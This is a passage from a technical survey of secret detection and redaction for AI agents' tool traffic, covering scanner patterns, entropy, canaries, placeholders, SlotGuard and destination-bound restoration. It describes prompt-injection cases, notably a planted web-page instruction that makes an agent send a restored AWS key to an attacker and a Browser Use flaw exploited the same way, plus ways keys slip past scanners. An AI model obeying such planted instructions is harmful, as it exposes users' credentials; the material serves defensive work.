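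The 80.5% is a share of the vulnerable skills, and the 352 skills make up only about 2% of the whole sample. The first step may have missed some, because it could fully analyse only Python and JavaScript. A filter that checks only arguments would miss the leak into the context, because the token goes from the script to the model without appearing in an argument. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent programs remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model receives it.

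### Where two products look

Pipelock looks for secrets mainly in outgoing text. According to the documentation for version 3.7.0 on Glama, it searches web requests and the arguments of MCP calls for them. It checks returned results for injected instructions, and the documentation mentions searching those results for secrets only when they are streamed. The documentation of Sure, a finance application that can run behind Pipelock, describes a similar division for its MCP traffic.

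The current secrets plugin for ContextForge, IBM's open-source MCP gateway, scans prompt input, tool output and fetched resources, according to PyPI's *Secrets Detection (Rust)*. The gateway runs plugins at fixed points called hooks, and the ContextForge plugin guide includes one just before a tool runs. In a sample configuration from IBM, a filter for personal data uses this hook, but the secrets plugin does not.

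In the running example, the ContextForge plugin could keep the API key out of the model's context if a tool printed it, but it would not detect the key in the URL that the agent gives to the page-fetching tool. Pipelock would check the URL, but it might let the printed key reach the model. To cover both directions, an operator needs both products, or one product with an extra check.

### Patterns for known kinds of key

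Many services give their keys a recognisable shape. A long-term access key ID for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, consists of "AKIA" and 16 capital letters or digits. Amazon's documentation uses AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE as a sample. Criveti (2025), in *Secrets Detection Plugin*, an earlier version of the ContextForge plugin, searches for such keys with this regular expression:

`\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b`

The part in brackets stands for one digit or capital letter, and `{16}` requires sixteen of them. Each `\b` marks a word boundary, so the pattern can't match inside a longer run of letters. The sample key fits the pattern. Pipelock also blocks it, and its documentation suggests testing the scanner with a URL that contains this key. Pipelock has 65 built-in patterns, which also cover cryptocurrency keys and financial identifiers.

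A string can match a key's format without being a working key. The sample key does not grant access to anything, and pleno-dlp shows how to add it to a list of strings to ignore. Another scanner, TruffleHog, can check with the provider whether a key works. A live proxy that did this would delay every message containing a possible key.

Criveti's plugin also has two broad patterns. One matches any run of at least 32 hexadecimal digits. The other is meant to catch base64 and matches any run of at least 24 letters, digits, plus signs and slashes. The first matches every full commit ID, the 40-digit number that identifies a version of a software project, and the second matches the harmless file path `usr/local/share/documents`. By default, the plugin blocked a message after a single match, so it blocked any tool result that contained a commit ID. The current plugin leaves broad patterns off unless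 the operator enables them.

### When the next character hides a key

A pattern can also miss a key because of the key's last character or the character after it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in twelve contexts, including a quoted value, a list and a web address.

In ten of these settings, Mishra's scanner, GitHub Autopilot, recognised at least 99.7% of the keys. For keys that ended in a hyphen, the figure fell to 52%. The scanner's pattern requires a word boundary after the key, but there is no boundary between a hyphen and a closing quotation mark because neither counts as part of a word. About one in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed all of these in Mishra's tests. Criveti's pattern for Google keys is built the same way and should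 fail in the same way.

Gitleaks 8.21.2 recognised nine kinds of key in the test. For six of them, including AWS keys, its patterns required one of a few characters after the key, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. It missed these keys when they were followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. Ampersands separate the values in a web address, so a proxy with these patterns would miss such a key in the middle of an address.

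Mishra's first attempt to fix the hyphen fault made two patterns fail in a case they had previously handled correctly. A developer who changes a pattern should test it again in every setting.

### Checksums

Some numbers contain check digits calculated from the other digits, which a filter can use to reject accidental matches. According to Help Net Security, Pipelock 2.3.0 had four such tests, covering payment card numbers, international bank account numbers, US bank routing numbers and a format for Bitcoin private keys.

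The Luhn algorithm, the test for card numbers, doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number passes if the total is divisible by 10. For example, 1230 passes because 0 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. Any other last digit would make it fail, so the test rejects about nine in ten random numbers.

Pipelock also uses a checksum for cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases, which consist of 12 to 24 ordinary English words from a fixed list. Without the checksum, a normal sentence made of words from that list could look like a secret.

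Checksums reduce false alarms but can't find a secret that the pattern has missed. They also don't help with the sample AWS key, because Amazon publishes no checksum for key IDs.

### Comparison with known secrets

If a filter has a list of the actual secrets, it can search for their exact values. This catches internal passwords and tokens that do not fit any public pattern. According to an older description, Pipelock applies this method to environment variables, but only to values with at least 16 characters and an entropy above 3.0 bits per character. These limits exclude ordinary values such as "true" and "production", which would cause frequent false matches, but they also exclude short passwords.

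This method fits poorly with Pipelock's principle that the proxy should hold none of the agent's secrets. A filter could instead store a hash of each secret, a fingerprint that an attacker can't practically turn back into a long random key. It would then hash every stretch of text of the right length to look for a match. A message of 1,000 characters contains 981 stretches of 20 characters, so the extra work is modest. Hashes protect short passwords poorly, because an attacker can guess many passwords and hash each one.

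A list also becomes outdated. If a tool logs in to a service and returns a new token, that token won't be on the list.

### Keywords near the secret

An AWS key ID comes with a secret access key, which has 40 characters and no fixed prefix. Criveti's pattern finds this key by matching "aws", then "secret" or "access", then an equals sign and 40 valid characters.

This works in a settings file with lines such as `aws_secret_access_key=…`, but it does badly on JSON, which uses a colon instead of an equals sign. If a tool returns structured data, the plugin also examines each value without its field name. The words "aws" and "secret" are in the name, so the keyword pattern cannot match them together with the secret value. A filter for tool traffic should search names and values together.

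Keywords also cause false alarms. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) found in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* that TruffleHog mistook "add-a-file-using-the-" for a GitLab token. The text was part of a URL in GitLab's documentation, so the required keyword "gitlab" was nearby. CASCADE's guard made a similar mistake when it blocked questions about forgotten passwords.

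### Entropy

A random key uses many different characters about equally often, while ordinary names and words tend to repeat some of them. Entropy measures this in bits per character:

`H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)`

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, and the sum includes every different character in the string. A string that repeats a single character has an entropy of 0. For AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, which has 20 characters, the calculation is as follows:

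| Characters | Share of each | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|
| A, three times | 3/20 | 0.41 |
| E, I, N and O, twice each | 2/20 | 4 × 0.332 = 1.33 |
| D, F, K, L, M, P, S, X and 7, once each | 1/20 | 9 × 0.216 = 1.94 |
| Total | | 3.68 |

A filter that flags strings above 4.0 bits per character therefore misses this key, although the AWS pattern catches it.

Some strings can never exceed an entropy of 4.0. Entropy is highest when all the different characters in a string are equally common. With k different characters, each then contributes (1/k) · log₂ k, so the total is log₂ k. A string of 16 characters or fewer has at most 16 different ones, and log₂ 16 is 4. Hexadecimal text whose letters are all capital or all small has only 16 possible characters, so it can't exceed 4.0 at any length. If it mixes capital and small letters, it has 22 possible characters and a limit of 4.46.

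Lowering the threshold would catch hexadecimal keys, but also a lot of harmless text. The documentation of tartufo, another scanner, warns that entropy checks flag many commit IDs and MD5 digests, which are fingerprints of files. Both are hexadecimal and look as random as a key, so no threshold can separate them from keys. Ordinary words can score highly too. The string "ThisIsAReallyLongString", an example from Basak and colleagues, has an entropy of 4.09, higher than the sample key's.

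Entropy is more useful when combined with other evidence. The engine described by ShieldNet 360 gives every candidate a score, which nearby keywords increase and entropy raises or lowers. A random-looking string can then count as a secret if it follows the word "token", but not if it appears in a list of file checksums.

### Canary secrets

A canary secret is a fake credential that an operator plants where a misled agent or an intruder is likely to find it. No legitimate task needs it, so its appearance in outgoing traffic is strong evidence of a leak. Pipelock has a command that generates canary secrets. The filter searches for the exact value, so it needs no pattern and should rarely raise a false alarm.

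Canaries can also show where a leak began. Chen and colleagues put a different marker in each skill's fake keys, so they could trace an exposed key to the skill that exposed it. The Dragos test mentioned earlier also relied on planted credentials.

A canary works best when an agent sends all its environment variables at once, because the canary is then among them. If the agent sends only one real key, the canary does not expose the leak. A canary can also appear in a tool result for innocent reasons, such as when an agent lists its settings to find a fault. An operator should therefore treat a canary in a request to an unknown website as much more serious than one in the output of a local command.

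### Repairing and decoding the text first

As with phrases, a filter has to undo disguises and encodings before it searches for secrets. Developers, as well as attackers, may encode secrets. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had written a secret into the code in base64.

In base64, the sample key becomes `QUtJQUlPU0ZPRE5ON0VYQU1QTEU=`, which the AWS pattern no longer matches. The encoded string has an entropy of 3.89, so a threshold of 4.0 misses it too. Pipelock decodes base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding and Unicode disguises before it applies its patterns. Criveti's plugin doesn't decode anything, and its broad base64 pattern would catch this string only because it flags almost any string of that length.

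Some repairs that help a phrase filter would damage a key:

- Case folding turns AKIA into akia, which the AWS pattern does not match.
- A leetspeak table turns the 7 in the sample key into a t.
- The Unicode Consortium's lookalike list turns the capital I into a lowercase l, so AKIA becomes AKlA.

The filter should search for secrets in a separate copy of the text. In that copy, it can safely delete invisible characters, apply NFKC and replace Cyrillic or Greek lookalikes with ASCII letters, because the common key formats contain only ASCII characters. It should leave ASCII letters and digits unchanged until it decodes them.

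Mishra's twelve settings include no encoded keys, and Mishra expects that testing encoded keys would reveal more faults.

### Secrets split between two chunks

Some services send a response in chunks so that the recipient can start reading before the rest arrives. If one chunk ends in "AKIAIOSF" and the next begins with "ODNN7EXAMPLE", neither matches the AWS pattern by itself.

Scanners usually use a rolling window to catch secrets split between chunks. The scanner keeps the end of the text it has already read, adds the next chunk and searches both together. For a 20-character key, it has to keep at least 19 characters, because a chunk may end just before the key's last character. Keeping a few more is useful because the pattern also depends on the characters next to the key.

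Pipelock searches each chunk and any text that spans chunks, and it ends the stream if it finds a secret. If it has already forwarded the first chunk by then, the recipient has 8 of the key's 20 characters but never gets the rest. To remove the key and let the stream continue, a scanner must hold back the last 19 characters until it has read what follows, which causes a short delay.

Other secrets are harder to handle:

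- Some tokens vary in length. Criveti's pattern for Slack tokens accepts from 10 to 48 characters after the prefix, so it can match before the whole token has arrived. A scanner that replaced the match immediately would let the rest of the token through. It should wait for a character that can't belong to the token.
- A private key can be thousands of characters long. Its first line identifies it, so the scanner can start withholding text there and continue until the line that marks the end.
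- Base64 can be split in the middle of a group of four characters. The scanner has to save the incomplete group and decode it with the next chunk.

### How accurate are secret scanners?

Most measurements come from source code. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories in which researchers had labelled 97,479 possible secrets by hand. The researchers found that 15,084 of these were real, with 4,457 different values. The table shows five of the scanners. *Precision* is the share of a scanner's alerts that flag real secrets.

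| Scanner | Precision | Different secrets found at least once | All occurrences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| Commercial X (anonymous) | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% |

The last column matters most for redaction, because removing one copy of a key helps little if another remains. The figures may understate how well some products can detect secrets, since a scanner that reports each secret only once will score poorly on this measure even if it could find every copy.

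Scanners also differ in which types of secret they detect well. Gitleaks found 99% of the distinct private keys but only 41% of database addresses with login details, while TruffleHog found 59% of the keys and 98% of the addresses. Basak and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a scanner that suits the kinds of secret they use. The researchers traced most false alarms to overly general patterns and poor use of entropy, and most misses to faulty patterns, missing patterns and skipped file types.

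SecretBench may favour TruffleHog and Gitleaks. *AssetHarvester* (2024) points out that SecretBench's creators used these two scanners to build it, and reports 86 secrets that it lacks.

More recent results vary widely with the test material. Mishra tested three scanners on 400 generated keys of ten kinds. GitHub Autopilot found all of them, TruffleHog found 60%, and Gitleaks found 80% or 90%, depending on how realistic the keys were. Each scanner found either every key of a given kind or none, so the test amounts to ten observations per scanner. Mishra concludes that it can't support a ranking.

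TruffleHog missed AWS key IDs that appeared alone but found them whenever the secret access key was in the same file. This is reasonable for source code, because the ID is of little use without the secret key. But in tool traffic, an agent may send the two in separate calls, and a scanner that examines each call separately would never have both.

False alarms also depended on the test material. GitHub Autopilot was the only scanner to raise false alarms on Mishra's constructed test set, with 17. But on the real code of three well-known Python projects, it raised the fewest alerts (10, compared to 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog).

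Live web applications resemble tool traffic more closely than source code does. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 secrets exposed by such applications. TruffleHog found 71 of them (36.6%) with 8 false alarms, a precision of 89.9%. SecretSifter, a scanner designed for live traffic, found 77.8% of the secrets with a precision of 86.3%.

*SecretSifter* (2026) reports results on a similar set of 198 secrets, but its scanner probably had an advantage. The paper acknowledges that the scanner and the test set came from the same organisation. The developers knew some of the credential types in advance, so the scanner may find fewer secrets elsewhere. None of these comparisons used messages between an agent and its tools.

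### Language models as a second check

A language model can use the surrounding text to judge whether a string is a real secret. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used 761 patterns to collect candidate strings, then gave each one to a model with about 200 characters of context. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4o reached 93.3% precision and 94.7% recall. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did better after training on the task, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.985.

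In *Argus* (2025), a group of cooperating language-model agents classified 94.9% of cases correctly, compared with 61.9% for Gitleaks and 57.7% for TruffleHog.

Rahman and colleagues' figures would be lower in practice. Half of the strings in their test of GPT-4o were real secrets, whereas only about 15% of the candidates in SecretBench are. If the model made errors at the same rates on all of SecretBench, its precision would fall to about 72%. The recall also counts only secrets that the patterns had already found. A model that checks only pattern matches can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a key that no pattern matched.

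With a remote model, the filter would also have to send every suspected secret to another company to check it. A small model on the operator's own computer avoids this, so the result for Llama 3.1 8B is more useful for an inspection proxy than the one for GPT-4o.

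## What should replace a secret so that the agent can still work?

### Four responses to one command

Suppose a user asks an agent to repeat a software setup on a second computer. The agent reads the setup script, which contains this line with Amazon's sample key:

`aws configure set aws_access_key_id AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`

The command saves the key ID in a settings file. The agent sends the command to an MCP tool that runs shell commands on the second computer, and a proxy finds the key in the tool call. The proxy can block the call or replace the key with a generic mask, a typed placeholder or a false value of the same format.

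| Response | What the tool receives in place of the key | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No message at all | The agent gets an error |
| Generic mask | `[REDACTED]` | The computer saves the mask as its key ID |
| Typed placeholder | `<pl:aws-access-key:1>` | The shell rejects the line, because < and > are commands to redirect data |
| False value | `AKIAZ4QK7RW2MXB6TJ5D` | The computer saves a key ID that does not work |

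None of these completes the setup, because the second computer needs the real key. The block and the typed placeholder fail immediately, but the mask and the false key cause an error only when the computer first contacts Amazon, when the cause is harder to find.

If the line is instead going to a remote model that only has to explain the script, any of the three replacements would work, because the model doesn't need the key. Blocking would withhold the rest of the script for no benefit.

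Blocking is the safe response when a filter cannot read a message well enough to rewrite it. Kindo's *MCP API data loss prevention* describes a gateway that redacts text in tool results but blocks the whole result if it contains audio, a binary attachment or an unknown type of content. The gateway also blocks results when it cannot apply its redaction policy, for instance during an outage. Kindo tells developers to treat the resulting error as final, because a retry will fail too.

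A generic mask is the same for every secret. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for building coding agents that uses the mask `<secret-hidden>`. The toolkit's shell tool looks for the names of stored secrets in each command, supplies their values as environment variables, and masks the values in the output. The agent refers to a secret by its name, so the program never has to turn a mask back into a value.

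Without such names, using the same mask for every secret causes two problems. If a service fails because two settings files contain different keys, a model that sees `[REDACTED]` in both cannot find the fault. *Placeholder factories*, from the documentation of a redaction library, points out that if the model copies the mask into a command, no program can tell which secret belongs there.

### Pipelock's typed placeholders

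A typed placeholder shows what kind of secret it replaced and usually includes a number. Pipelock introduced such placeholders in April 2026. It replaces the first AWS access key with `<pl:aws-access-key:1>`, where "pl" stands for Pipelock. A model or program that receives the message can still see that the field held a key.

The Pipelock proxy parses the JSON of an outgoing request, replaces every secret it recognises in field names and values with a placeholder, and writes the JSON out again. It blocks any request it cannot parse. The operator can also limit message size, nesting depth and the number of replacements. Pipelock's changelog describes the method as irreversible. The proxy keeps no table of the original values, so nobody can recover a key from its placeholder. The signed log records only how many secrets of each kind the proxy replaced.

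The changelog specifies one placeholder per class and occurrence. If this is meant literally, two copies of the same key get different numbers, so a reader couldn't tell they were equal. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives repeated values the same placeholder for this reason. Reusing placeholders would help an agent compare settings files, but it also reveals which secrets are identical.

### False values of the same format

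Programs often check a value's format before using it. A fake key with the right prefix, length and characters passes these checks and contains nothing a shell would misinterpret. Replacing a value this way is called format-preserving substitution.

Replacing personal details with invented ones of the same type has done well on ordinary chat. *SurrogateShield* (2026) tested this on 1,124 queries. The altered text scored 94.85% on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, well above the score for placeholders. The system added about 26 milliseconds per query.

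*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared removing sensitive details with replacing them, and found that invented details often became false premises in tasks that depended on accuracy. If a query gives a person's age as 34 instead of 71, advice based on that age will be wrong.

A key has no such meaning, so a false one should mislead a model less. It can still cause trouble when the key itself matters. An agent investigating a failed login may test the false key, see Amazon reject it, and report that the real one has expired. A false key in a bug report could also lead someone to revoke credentials that never leaked. A visible placeholder avoids both mistakes, because the model and the reader can see that something is missing.

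### Reversible and irreversible redaction

Redaction is reversible if a trusted component can turn the replacement back into the secret. This component can restore the key in the example command just before the second computer runs it.

LLM-Redactor does this for text sent to a remote model. It keeps a table of placeholders and original values in memory and looks for the same placeholders in the model's reply. It encloses each placeholder in unusual Unicode brackets so that ordinary text is unlikely to contain one. The match must be exact, so if the model drops a bracket or changes a number, the user receives the altered placeholder.

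Waterwall, another proxy, uses placeholders that resemble Pipelock's, but it can reverse them by looking up the original values in its memory. The part after the type is the start of a fingerprint calculated from the secret and Waterwall's own key, according to its *Redaction Model*. The same secret therefore always gets the same placeholder until the program restarts, and the model provider cannot calculate the secret from the placeholder.

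A table of originals is a new collection of secrets that the operator has to protect, and it grows with use. *Prεεmpt* (2025) avoids the table by transforming values with a key. The operator has to protect the key instead, but it stays the same size however much text a user sends.

Irreversible redaction is enough when nobody will need the original, as with monitoring records. Grafana offers a sanitizer that replaces secrets in these records with category labels before an application sends them to be stored. In a conversation, irreversible redaction can make the reply useless. In an example from EmpireTwo's *Gaze*, a tool for hiding personal data, an agent reports sending a confirmation to `<REDACTED>`, so the application cannot tell which customer the reply concerns.

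### How SlotGuard works

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) combines several of these methods in a system for agents. It normally runs inside the agent program, between the local tools and a remote model. It replaces sensitive values in everything the program sends to the model and restores them in the tool calls the model writes.

The system distinguishes secrets from what Xia and Park call structural bindings, such as file paths, host names and email addresses. These don't grant access but can reveal who a user is or what they are working on. Rules find most secrets and structural bindings, and a small local model can suggest more.

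SlotGuard keeps a table for each session that pairs every protected value with its replacement. For structural bindings, it calculates an identifier:

`u(v) = HMAC_k(τ(v) ‖ v)`

Here v is the value, τ(v) is its type, ‖ joins the two, and k is a secret key that SlotGuard creates for the session. HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a key into a fixed-length fingerprint. The same path gets the same identifier throughout a session but a different one in the next, so the provider cannot link sessions by comparing identifiers, though it may still be able to link them through the surrounding text.

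For file paths, SlotGuard keeps the parts that help a model work. In one of the paper's examples, with readable labels instead of fingerprints, it changes

`/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`

to

`[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`

The replacement hides the user, the company and the subject of the document from the model, but still shows that the file is a PDF in a folder called "legal".

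Secrets get false values. SlotGuard picks one at random from all the strings that share the features it has chosen to keep:

`z ~ Uniform(F_m)`

In this formula, z is the false value, m is the list of kept features and F_m is the set of strings with those features. If the kept features of the sample AWS key are the prefix AKIA, the length and the use of capital letters and digits, F_m contains 36¹⁶ strings, or about 8 × 10²⁴. The provider learns from z that the original was probably an AWS key, but nothing about its other sixteen characters.

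A table of whole values misses a secret that appears in a different form. For example, a log might print the first half of a token on one line and the second half on another. SlotGuard therefore also keeps a graph that links each protected value to places where it appears inside a longer string, in pieces or in a simple variant, and to later references by keyword. It uses these links to replace the related text too. The graph relies on keywords and patterns, so the links don't cover paraphrases.

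With the setup script from the beginning of this section, the process would be as follows:

1. The agent program reads the script. SlotGuard replaces the real key with a false one and records the pair in its table.
2. The model receives the script and writes a tool call with the false key.
3. SlotGuard finds the false key in the table and puts the real one into the call on the user's computer.
4. If the tool's output contains the real key, SlotGuard replaces it with the same false key before the model receives the output.

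Before it restores a path, SlotGuard checks that the identifier is in the table, has the expected type and leads to a permitted folder. These checks are meant to stop a model from using an invented identifier or adding shell commands to a path. SlotGuard treats any identifier that is not in the table as ordinary text.

### What SlotGuard's tests measured

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial agent sessions and counted how many the model provider could read or piece together.

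| Method | Sessions with a leak | Credentials leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Typed placeholders | 100% | 23.5% |
| False values without the graph | 100% | 23.5% |
| Full SlotGuard | 0% | 0% |

The 23.5% consists entirely of the 200 credentials, one per session, that the researchers had split into pieces. The simpler methods hid all the others, so the graph's practical benefit depends on how often real tools print a secret in pieces, which the test did not measure. In a separate test with 9,229 file paths, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive.

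The second question was whether agents could still work, so four models attempted the same 200 tasks with each kind of replacement. The typed placeholders in this test were reversible and replaced paths as well as secrets.

| Model | Original text | Generic mask | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
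| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic masks left only 5 of the 200 tasks solvable. SlotGuard cost three of the models two percentage points or less, and DeepSeek 10.5.

These results are probably better evidence about file paths than about keys. A model can't name a file if a mask or an opaque label has replaced the whole path. Xia and Park also built 160 tasks from an existing benchmark, all about choosing the right file, and got similar results. No answers were correct with generic masks, compared with 27% to 37% with typed placeholders and 87.5% to 95% with SlotGuard.

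There is much less evidence that false keys help an agent. In a test of 12 tasks with a small model, the agent solved 10 with SlotGuard and 6 with a version that didn't use false values. An operator who only wants to hide keys shouldn't expect typed placeholders to do as badly as they did in the table.

Rewriting the text adds little delay. SlotGuard took a median of 14.4 microseconds to rewrite one turn of an agent's work, and less than 100 microseconds for a 6 KB turn. The optional local model took about 0.74 seconds, so it runs separately. The choice of replacement also affected the remote models' speed. DeepSeek took 4.7 seconds per task with SlotGuard and 1.3 with typed placeholders, while Kimi took 5.8 with SlotGuard and 26.2 with typed placeholders.

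SlotGuard restored all 9,229 paths correctly and rejected 64 invalid requests. In a set of 24 difficult inputs, it failed on one, an absolute path to the usual location of the administrator account's private login key. SlotGuard should have refused this path because it was outside the folders the user had permitted.

All the sessions were artificial, and the researchers knew where each secret was. They didn't compare SlotGuard with the secret scanners that companies use, or test whether a determined attacker could work out hidden values from the surrounding text. They assume the adversary is a model provider that answers correctly but may keep and read what it receives. They trust the tools, the files and the agent program.

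### When a hijacked agent uses a placeholder

In most prompt injection attacks, the provider is honest and the adversary wrote a web page or document. Reversible redaction can fail completely against this kind of adversary.

Suppose the agent in the example later reads a page with a planted instruction to "verify" the AWS key with some website. The model has only the false key, so it puts that key into a request to the website. If a trusted component restores secrets in every tool call, it replaces the false key with the real one, and the website receives the real key even though the model never saw it. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard cannot stop exfiltration through prompt injection. Their paper describes restoring a secret when a local tool call requires it, but describes no check on where the call sends the secret.

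Restoration can also defeat an outbound filter. If the filter inspects the tool call before restoration, the call doesn't yet contain the real key. If it inspects the request afterwards, it finds the key but must still allow legitimate uses, so it needs a way to identify legitimate destinations.

Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, had this weakness. It showed the model placeholders instead of credentials, then restored the credentials in the model's output. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found that text on a web page could make the agent hand over the real credentials, and rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

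Making placeholders impossible to guess solves only part of the problem. If placeholders are numbered and reversible, an attacker can put the first AWS placeholder in a web page, and the agent may repeat it. *SecureClaw* (2026) instead uses random handles of at least 128 bits. With 100 valid handles and a billion guesses, the chance of guessing one is at most about 3 in 10²⁸. The paper's security proof shows that even an attacker who controls the whole agent program learns only the handles and harmless details such as their types, unless a trusted component explicitly releases a secret. But a hijacked agent already has its handles in context and doesn't need to guess them, so the decision to release a secret must also take account of its destination.

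### Restoring a secret only for the right destination

Researchers worked on the same problem for password managers long before agents existed. When a password manager fills in a login form, any script on the page can read the password. Stock and Johns proposed filling in a random stand-in and replacing it with the password only as the request leaves the browser. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, built this into Firefox about a decade later. Their browser replaces the stand-in only under three conditions:

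- The request is going to the site for which the user saved the password, with the same protocol, domain and port.
- The form field has the same name as the one that the password manager filled in.
- The field contains the stand-in and nothing else.

The condition on the field is needed because even the right site can reveal a secret. Some pages display what a user has typed, for example in a message that a username doesn't exist. A hostile script could redirect the password to such a page on the same site and read it there. Gautam and colleagues recommend that password managers also store the exact address that should receive the password.

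For each secret, an agent needs similar rules on which tool may use it, which host may receive it, and where in the request it may appear. In the example, a rule could allow the AWS key only in requests to Amazon's servers. If the agent put the false key in a request to any other website, the request would then go out with the false key still in it.

A shell makes such a rule hard to enforce inside the agent program. A command can start a program that contacts several hosts, and the command text may not name any of them. Once a component restores the key in the command, it can no longer control where the key goes. Restoring the key at the network exit is safer because the destination is known there.

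Daytona runs isolated computers for agents. According to Daytona's *Secrets*, programs on such a computer see only a placeholder for each secret. A proxy outside the computer inserts the real value if an encrypted web request carries the placeholder in a header and is going to a host on the secret's list of permitted hosts. Other hosts receive the placeholder. If a permitted host includes the real value in its response, the proxy changes it back to the placeholder before the response reaches the agent's computer. Deno offers a similar service.

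Daytona makes the host list optional. Without one, the proxy inserts the secret into requests to any host, so a hijacked agent could send the secret to an attacker's server, just as it could with unrestricted restoration. A wildcard in the list also needs care, because it permits every subdomain.

Browser Use has since stopped restoring secrets automatically. According to Browser Use's *Sensitive data*, the current version raises an error if the agent tries to type one of the old placeholders. The agent has to request a secret by name through a special function, which checks the address of the part of the page that will receive the text. If the function can't determine that address, it doesn't type a secret that is restricted to certain domains. It checks embedded frames separately, so permission to type a secret on a shop's site doesn't extend to another company's payment form on the same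 page. Browser Use's documentation for its online service adds that once the secret is in the field, the page and an agent with access to the browser can read it.

Destination rules also don't limit what an agent does with a secret at a permitted host. A hijacked agent that is allowed to use the AWS key with Amazon could delete files there without seeing or leaking the key.

### Calls that break

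Irreversible redaction avoids the danger of restoration. If Pipelock replaces the AWS key in a request to the attacker's website, the attacker receives `<pl:aws-access-key:1>`, and no component can turn this back into the key. But the same replacement would make a legitimate request to Amazon fail.

Pipelock deals with part of this problem by making exceptions to its blocking rules. According to the documentation on Glama, its core patterns block requests to almost every destination if the body contains a secret. They let a provider's own key through to that provider, in the part of the request where it belongs, and they let a message through if Pipelock has fully replaced the secret and the operator trusts the host. The first exception has the same purpose as destination-bound restoration, except that the agent holds the real key throughout.

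Restoration fails if a program changes the placeholder before sending it. Gautam and colleagues compared requests from 573 login pages with and without their system. On 554 pages (97%), the requests were identical. Another 11 hashed the placeholder instead of the password, and 8 changed it in some other way that prevented the browser from recognising it. Daytona's proxy has the same limitation, except that it decodes the base64 in a common type of login header, inserts the secret and encodes the result again. It does not replace placeholders in the body of a request or in a URL, so it does not work with services that accept a key only there.

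The setup in the example would run into this limitation too. Amazon's tool needs the secret access key as well as the key ID. It never sends the secret key, but uses it to sign each request, and Amazon checks the signature. If the settings file contains a placeholder for the secret key, the tool calculates a wrong signature, and a proxy that only replaces text cannot correct it. For such services, the operator has to give the signing program the real key or move the signing to a trusted component.

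## How do secrets leak despite redaction, and what catches them?

A filter can redact only the secrets it recognises, and each way of missing one needs a different countermeasure. It misses a secret if it isn't built to detect the format, if a program has transformed the value, if the value is split across several messages, or if an attacker has hidden it in output that looks ordinary.

### Secrets that are not on the list

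GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code stored with GitHub, compares the jobs' logs with a list of known secrets. Job logs can be public, so the service removes the secrets that a developer has registered, both in plain form and in common encodings such as base64. GitHub's documentation describes several gaps in this method:

- A job can create a new secret. If it uses a private key to sign a login token, the token also grants access, but it isn't on the list unless the developer registers it.
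- A developer may register a whole block of structured data, such as JSON, as one secret. If the log then contains only one value from the block, an exact search for the block finds nothing.
- The service redacts only the secrets that the current job uses.

The remedy for the first two gaps is to register every sensitive value separately, including new and encoded ones. An inspection proxy could do part of this automatically. When a tool logs in to a service and receives a labelled token, the proxy could add the token to its list before forwarding the response.

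### The GitHub Action attack of March 2025

Registering encoded values helps against accidents, but an attacker can choose a form that nobody has registered. This happened with tj-actions/changed-files, an "action" (a reusable component for GitHub's jobs) that lists the files a developer has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a GitHub-reviewed advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes the attack of 14 and 15 March 2025:

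1. The attackers changed the action's version labels to point to malicious code, so projects that requested a familiar version ran the new code.
2. The code downloaded a script that searched the memory of the program running the job for secrets.
3. It encoded the secrets in base64 and printed them in the job's log.
4. Where the log was public, anyone could read and decode them.

The advisory tells users to decode suspicious log output twice, which implies that the attackers encoded the secrets in base64 twice. A search for a plain secret or its single base64 encoding would then miss it. A redactor that decoded the log repeatedly before searching it could have found the secrets.

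CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirms the compromise. The exposed secrets included access keys, private keys, GitHub tokens and tokens for the software registry npm. GitHub had already warned, in documentation for a version it retired in July 2024, that log redaction is "not a true security boundary" because code in a job can send a secret to the log on purpose.

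The security company StepSecurity detected the attack through the unexpected network request that downloaded the script. A destination allowlist, which limits the network addresses a program may contact, could have blocked that download. But it could not have stopped the leak, because the secrets leaked through a log that every job may write to.

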